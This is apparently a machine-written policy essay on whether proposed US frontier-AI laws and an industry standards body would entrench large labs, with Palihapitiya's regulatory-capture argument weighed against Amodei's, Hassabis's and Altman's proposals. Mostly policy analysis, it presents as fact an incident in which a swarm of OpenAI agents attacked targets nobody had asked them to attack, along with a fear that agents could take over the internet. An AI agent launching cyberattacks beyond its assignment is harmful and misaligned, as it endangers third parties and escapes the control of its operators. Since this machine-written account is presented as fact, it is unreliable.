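Fewer entrants doesn't necessarily mean large firms gain. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) looked more directly at whether large firms gained by tracking the outside technology suppliers used by more than 27,000 popular websites. Soon after the GDPR took effect, the sites used 15 percent fewer suppliers for EU visitors and were more likely to drop small ones. Concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent, and Google and Facebook gained share. Most of the change had faded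 by the end of 2018, though it lasted longer among advertising suppliers.

Both studies support Palihapitiya's general point that a well-meant rule can reduce the number of small competitors. But they are weak evidence about a rule like SB 1047, because the GDPR applies to a one-person app studio as well as to Google, while SB 1047 would have applied to almost no startups. The results are a better guide to what would happen if lawmakers answered Newsom's complaint by dropping the size threshold.

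Research on drug approval is more relevant to licensing. Daniel Carpenter, who co-wrote the strict definition of capture, has spent much of his career studying the FDA. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) consider whether "approval regulation", in which a government licence depends on the results of required experiments, would suit frontier models. They conclude that simply copying it would be a poor fit. A drug is the same chemical in every pharmacy, but it is hard to define the regulated product when a model keeps changing after its release. Regulators also don't understand the possible harms well, the harms may spread from one system to another, and many different parties are involved in building and using a model.

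Palihapitiya had told Sacks in 2023 that drug companies also have to negotiate what a trial will measure. Carpenter and Ezell's analysis suggests a more basic problem, which is deciding when a modified model counts as a new product. If every fine-tuned version counted, each startup that adapted an open model would need its own approval, but if none did, a developer could get a harmless model approved and change it the next day. An agency would have to choose a rule between these extremes, and thousands of small firms would be waiting for its decision. Carpenter and Ezell think that experience with other kinds of AI rules and better testing methods could remove some of the obstacles, so they don't rule out approval permanently.

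### SB 53 and the bills before Congress

California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and have to publish a safety framework and follow it. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, mainly to publish basic information about each new model and report serious incidents. The law has no shutdown requirement and does not ban the release of risky models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that it binds only model developers, while SB 1047 would also have bound computing providers and auditors. It is hard to argue that SB 53 protects incumbents, since a company that publishes a model's weights can also publish a report.

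New York and Illinois have also passed frontier laws, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three states' laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The federal proposals go further. The July 2026 version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sorted developers into tiers, according to her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Each tier in this table also carries the duties of the tiers above it.

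| Tier | Whom it covers | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending, over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; pass a yearly audit; register |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, over three years | Retain a licensed outside body to assess its risk controls continuously |

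The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that about five companies would fall in the top tier. It also welcomes the lack of a revenue minimum in the bottom tier, because an earlier federal draft would have let a lab with billions from investors and no sales train frontier models without any obligations. Under the FRONTIER Act, such a well-funded startup would have only the lightest duties until it had revenue. The tiers put most of the fixed cost on the firms best able to pay it, which is roughly the reverse of what we would expect if the capture argument were right. Officials could raise the thresholds by rule, but the summary gives them no power to lower the thresholds.

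Two parts of the July version could still hurt smaller developers. First, the Commerce Secretary could suspend any frontier model, whatever the size of its developer, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Second, the 10²⁶ operations include both the original training run and any later "substantial modification". A startup that heavily modified a large open-weight model might therefore count as a frontier developer, even if it had done only a small fraction of the computation. The bill left a new Commerce Department official to define "substantial", which gave startups less certainty than SB 1047's $10 million rule.

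Trahan has since revised the bill, and there are now two stronger proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three as they stood on 4 December. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, requiring approval before an advanced model is released. This is close to what Altman requested in 2023, and it raises the same question of which models count as advanced.

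The third is the SAFE AI Act, a draft that its sponsors call bipartisan in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). According to Hashim and colleagues, it would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Regulators could also limit how quickly a developer's models improve. Such a limit could protect the leaders even if it applied equally to everyone, because challengers can't catch up if they aren't allowed to improve faster than the leaders. A limit on the leaders alone would help challengers catch up.

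The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Unless the final text exempts copies outside the developer's control, a company that publishes its weights would remain liable for such actions by copies it cannot see or switch off.

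## Do the large labs want these rules, and would an industry body do better?

Palihapitiya's argument starts from the claim that the large labs want binding rules because the rules would hold back their competitors. The fight over SB 1047 doesn't fit that claim well. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill in 2024, although its $100 million threshold spared nearly every startup and the three companies could easily have paid for its audits. OpenAI wrote to the bill's author that the federal government should handle such risks and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in startups, also opposed it.

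Anthropic took a middle position. In July 2024 it asked legislators to drop a proposed new state regulator from the bill and to limit the state's power to act before any harm occurred. Legislators largely agreed, and Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A company hoping to capture a regulator would be unlikely to ask the state not to create one. Elon Musk, who runs the rival lab xAI, supported the bill.

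Altman's record is harder to interpret. In May 2023 he asked the Senate for a licensing agency. Two years later he told another Senate committee that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before companies release their models. If he had wanted licences to keep rivals out, he would have had more reason to want them in 2025, after DeepSeek had shown how cheaply a rival could catch up. But the change doesn't make him look disinterested either, because by then the president wanted light regulation and OpenAI was asking the federal government to override state AI laws. He may just have been asking each administration for the best terms OpenAI was likely to get.

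By the summer of 2026 the leaders of all three incumbents were asking for rules again. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares their proposals:

- Amodei wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block a model's release from its first day.
- Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, wanted a body that the industry would fund and the government would oversee.
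- Altman wanted an international forum, led by the United States, that would certify countries and companies.

All three were aiming at the most powerful models. But Axios points out that the big labs, unlike startups and open-source developers, already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process.

A lab might also have a less sinister reason to want a formal process. The Trump administration had just restricted or delayed access to frontier models twice, first Anthropic's and then OpenAI's, without a settled procedure. A company in that position might well prefer a regulator with written rules, regardless of how those rules affected its competitors.

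### Amodei's call to slow down

Anthropic has campaigned for regulation more consistently than the other large labs. It endorsed California's SB 53 before the governor signed it, and Amodei publicly fought a 2025 attempt in Congress to block state AI laws. He went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), arguing that the whole industry should slow down.

He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he thought that development could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

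His plan had three steps. Each lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then try to coordinate with China. Altman agreed within hours, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), and Hassabis and Musk backed the plan's direction. On 29 September the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

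Amodei (2026) followed on 30 November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. Labs would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to help build the next one. The government could also block models that reached dangerous levels of ability without adequate safeguards. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, notes that this power would extend to training runs inside a lab, and describes the result as close to a licence to train.

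Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan regulatory capture. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote in a post quoted by VandeHei and Allen. He also said the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. He is right that an embedded evaluator costs a small lab proportionally more. His point about custom models is weaker, because Amodei was proposing rules for *frontier* AI. A firm that adapts a model to read invoices would be affected only if the law counted its version as a new frontier model. The July version of the FRONTIER Act left that question to an official.

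### What fits the capture account

Some of the evidence looks bad for Anthropic. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to slow it, and that it was preparing to sell shares to the public while advertising a $30 trillion market. One group found that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before (ABC News, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026). Amodei also wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

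That last remark might mean that Anthropic wants to keep its lead by law. It might also mean that no lab can slow down alone without falling behind, so all of them need to be bound at once. Under either reading, we would expect the leading company to ask for a rule that covers everybody, so the request is weak evidence of its motive.

If a leading lab trains a new model every six months and immediately uses it to help build the next, a 90-day wait would take away the new model's help for half of each cycle. A challenger whose new model is no better than the open models it already uses would lose almost nothing by waiting. The leader would also reach each capability threshold first. These two rules would therefore burden Anthropic in ways they wouldn't burden a company well behind it, although a challenger would eventually have to pay for the same safeguards out of a smaller budget.

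Amodei also turned down legal protection that an incumbent, or a bootlegger in Yandle's terms, would normally want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that a company's compliance with AI legislation should not protect it from liability.

Amodei's position on state laws is more ambiguous. He wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed. This seems to count against the capture account, because a firm with a friendly federal regulator would usually want federal rules to override state ones. But if Sacks is right that a patchwork of state laws is a trap for startups, a large lab might be happy with the patchwork.

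Anthropic has also accepted some burdens voluntarily. It has begun working with embedded evaluators, delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks and, as Parekh reports, adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period. These are real but small burdens for a company in the lead, and 14 days is much shorter than the 60 to 90 that Amodei proposed for everyone.

OpenAI took a different position in November, when Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. They named no government role or means of enforcement, Parekh notes, and unenforced limits can't keep a startup out of the market.

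### Capture by blocking rules

Palihapitiya says that money will sway the officials who write and apply the rules. Researchers who study the AI industry's influence mostly agree that it is strong, but they expect it to have the opposite effect.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about capture in American policy on general-purpose AI. The experts were mainly worried that capture would leave AI without regulation, or with weak regulation, or with rules that favoured some policy goals over others. The researchers counted how many interviews mentioned each channel of influence:

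| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (influencing which problems policymakers take up) | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture (influence over researchers) | 10 |
| Information management (control over what policymakers learn) | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status (officials' deference to prestigious firms) | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

None of these channels requires bribery. Palihapitiya's complaint about who got to shape Biden's order would fit the status channel. But the study measures what 17 people believed in 2024, and a count of mentions doesn't show how much any channel changed a rule. The experts also spoke before the labs' 2026 campaign for binding rules, which might have changed some of their answers.

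In a newer, broader study, *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) examined news coverage around large international AI events for signs that companies were influencing policy. They found 27 established patterns of corporate capture, and the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* likens the techniques to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News stories are a reasonable place to look for lobbying, but they over-represent what reporters find interesting. A catalogue of techniques also doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, because it doesn't show that policy changed.

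The campaign money that companies and investors had disclosed by early 2026 fits the experts' fear better than Palihapitiya's. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI rules, said it had raised $125 million in 2025, with Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among its main backers. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. These figures leave out the rest of the midterm campaign and ordinary lobbying, so they don't show who spent more overall, but they do show that the large labs and their leaders were not all funding the same side.

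The LessWrong post *Reverse regulatory capture* uses its title for cases in which industry interests cry "regulatory capture" to oppose regulation. The idea is useful, but it can be applied as lazily as the accusation of capture itself, because someone who profits from weak rules may still be right that a particular rule is captured.

Groups other than the labs might also capture an AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, all of which have political influence. A central regulator might protect these groups from AI, which would hurt OpenAI as well as its smaller rivals. Palihapitiya's argument leaves this out, though an established trade keeping out a cheaper substitute is perhaps the more traditional kind of regulatory capture.

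### What a backer's profit tells us

The support of Yandle's bootleggers didn't make Sunday closing a bad law, but it was a reason to read the law's details. Anthropic's possible gain likewise doesn't mean that a dangerous model should go untested, but it is a reason to check who would license the evaluators, whether a small lab would have to pay for its own, and whether the officials who set the capability thresholds used to work for an incumbent.

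Palihapitiya has interests too. He founded 8090, a company that uses AI models to build software for businesses, and he said on All-In in October 2025 that it had moved much of its work to Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, because it was far cheaper than OpenAI's and Anthropic's. His firm Social Capital was also an early investor in Groq, which makes chips for running AI models and sells access to open-weight ones. (Nvidia agreed in December 2025 to license Groq's technology, in a deal reported at about $20 billion, so some of that investment may already have paid off.)

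Rules that made good open models scarcer would probably raise 8090's costs. That gives Palihapitiya's listeners a reason to check what the public would lose if a dangerous open model spread, which he leaves out of his calculation. His financial interest doesn't make him wrong about open models, any more than Anthropic's share sale makes Amodei wrong about swarms of agents. But if he thinks such an interest discredits Amodei's case, he should explain why it doesn't discredit his own.

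### The body Hassabis proposed

In July 2026 Palihapitiya backed an alternative from Hassabis, the head of an incumbent lab. Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation that American securities brokers fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees.

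The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". At first, its developer would share it with the body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test it for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that it deceives people or evades its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The rules would apply equally to open and closed models from any country, but models below the thresholds would be exempt. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

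In *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, Peers lists Palihapitiya among the investors and executives who praised Hassabis' plan, along with Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella. Palihapitiya supported it because he thought such a body would stop a few firms from using their capital to "pull the ladder up". Hassabis wanted the body running within months, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The White House was soon reviewing a version under the SEC.

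Sacks gave the idea of an industry body conditional support in July. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks thought it had merit and preferred it to direct government regulation. He later turned against it and called it a "Trojan horse". According to Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026), a summary of an August episode of All-In, he argued that the body would really be a government agency with the power to approve models before release, and that new models would wait in a queue while the incumbents stayed safe from disruption. He also predicted that regulators would ban open models by applying safety standards that such models, by design, cannot meet.

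Sacks is right about what the body would become, because its mandatory phase would amount to pre-market approval. Palihapitiya asked for much the same thing in April 2023. His endorsement of Hassabis's plan suggests that he may never have stopped wanting a few dangerous products reviewed before release, and that in 2026 he objects more to who would run the review than to the review itself.

### Would industry funding help?

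The exemption for models below the thresholds protects most startups. A threshold based on benchmarks can also rise as the field advances, which could exempt last year's frontier model. But a small company that found a cheap way to match the leaders would be subject to the rules immediately, and its competitors would be providing most of the funding for the body that tested it. Hassabis also proposes that the labs help write the first tests. They probably know more than anyone else about what to test, but they could favour tests that suit their own models.

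Open-weight developers would again be at a disadvantage, because Hassabis expects labs to work with the body on critical flaws that appear after release. The body might therefore be stricter with open models before release, unless it wrote separate standards for them. Seats for open-source representatives might help, depending on how many there were.

Hassabis also says the body could coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs if the danger were serious enough. Antitrust lawyers usually regard an agreement among competitors to hold back product improvements as a cartel, and Amodei acknowledged in September that some kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. Safety might require a slowdown, but it would be risky to leave that decision to a body that depends on the companies concerned for its funding.

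FINRA's own history gives critics plenty to work with, but most of it concerns leniency. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of serving brokers over investors. Brad Bennett, once its head of enforcement, said its fines were so low that some larger brokerages found it cheaper to pay them now and then than to comply properly. The consulting firm SLCG looked at FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted". In the first year FINRA applied the label to no firm at all, while SLCG thought at least 13 had earned it. (SLCG advises law firms in securities disputes, so it has interests here as well.)

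This is evidence of corrosive capture through lax enforcement. Sacks instead claimed that FINRA protects big banks by blocking startups. The number of brokerages under FINRA fell from about 5,000 in 2007 to about 3,300 in 2023, as we would expect if he were right. But the financial crisis, mergers and falling commissions would also have reduced the number, so the decline is weak evidence by itself.

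An AI body might be more exposed to pressure from its funders than FINRA is. If five labs paid equal shares, each could threaten to withdraw a fifth of the budget. An equal share among FINRA's 3,300 brokerages would be about 0.03 percent, though its larger members pay more. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare the arrangement to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the companies whose debt they rated. FINRA requires its public governors to outnumber those from the industry, but Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note a worry that public members can develop conflicts of interest over time and shift the board's priorities.

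Nguyen and colleagues propose that funders outside the industry pay for the standards that define a safe model, that the labs pay for shared testing equipment, and that independent institutions carry out the evaluations. The labs would also have to commit funding and model access for several years, so that none could quietly withdraw either after a bad result. This would reduce the incumbents' influence over the standards, but the evaluators would still need to hire people who understand frontier models, and most of those people work at the labs.

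The deep learning researcher Yoshua Bengio wanted a clear timetable for making the tests mandatory, and Kahn reports that he also called for independent audits. He has a point, because a lab can skip a voluntary test that it expects to fail. But whoever controls mandatory tests can keep a competitor off the American market. Palihapitiya supported the body to stop a few rich firms from shutting out competitors, but under Hassabis's version those firms would provide most of its budget.
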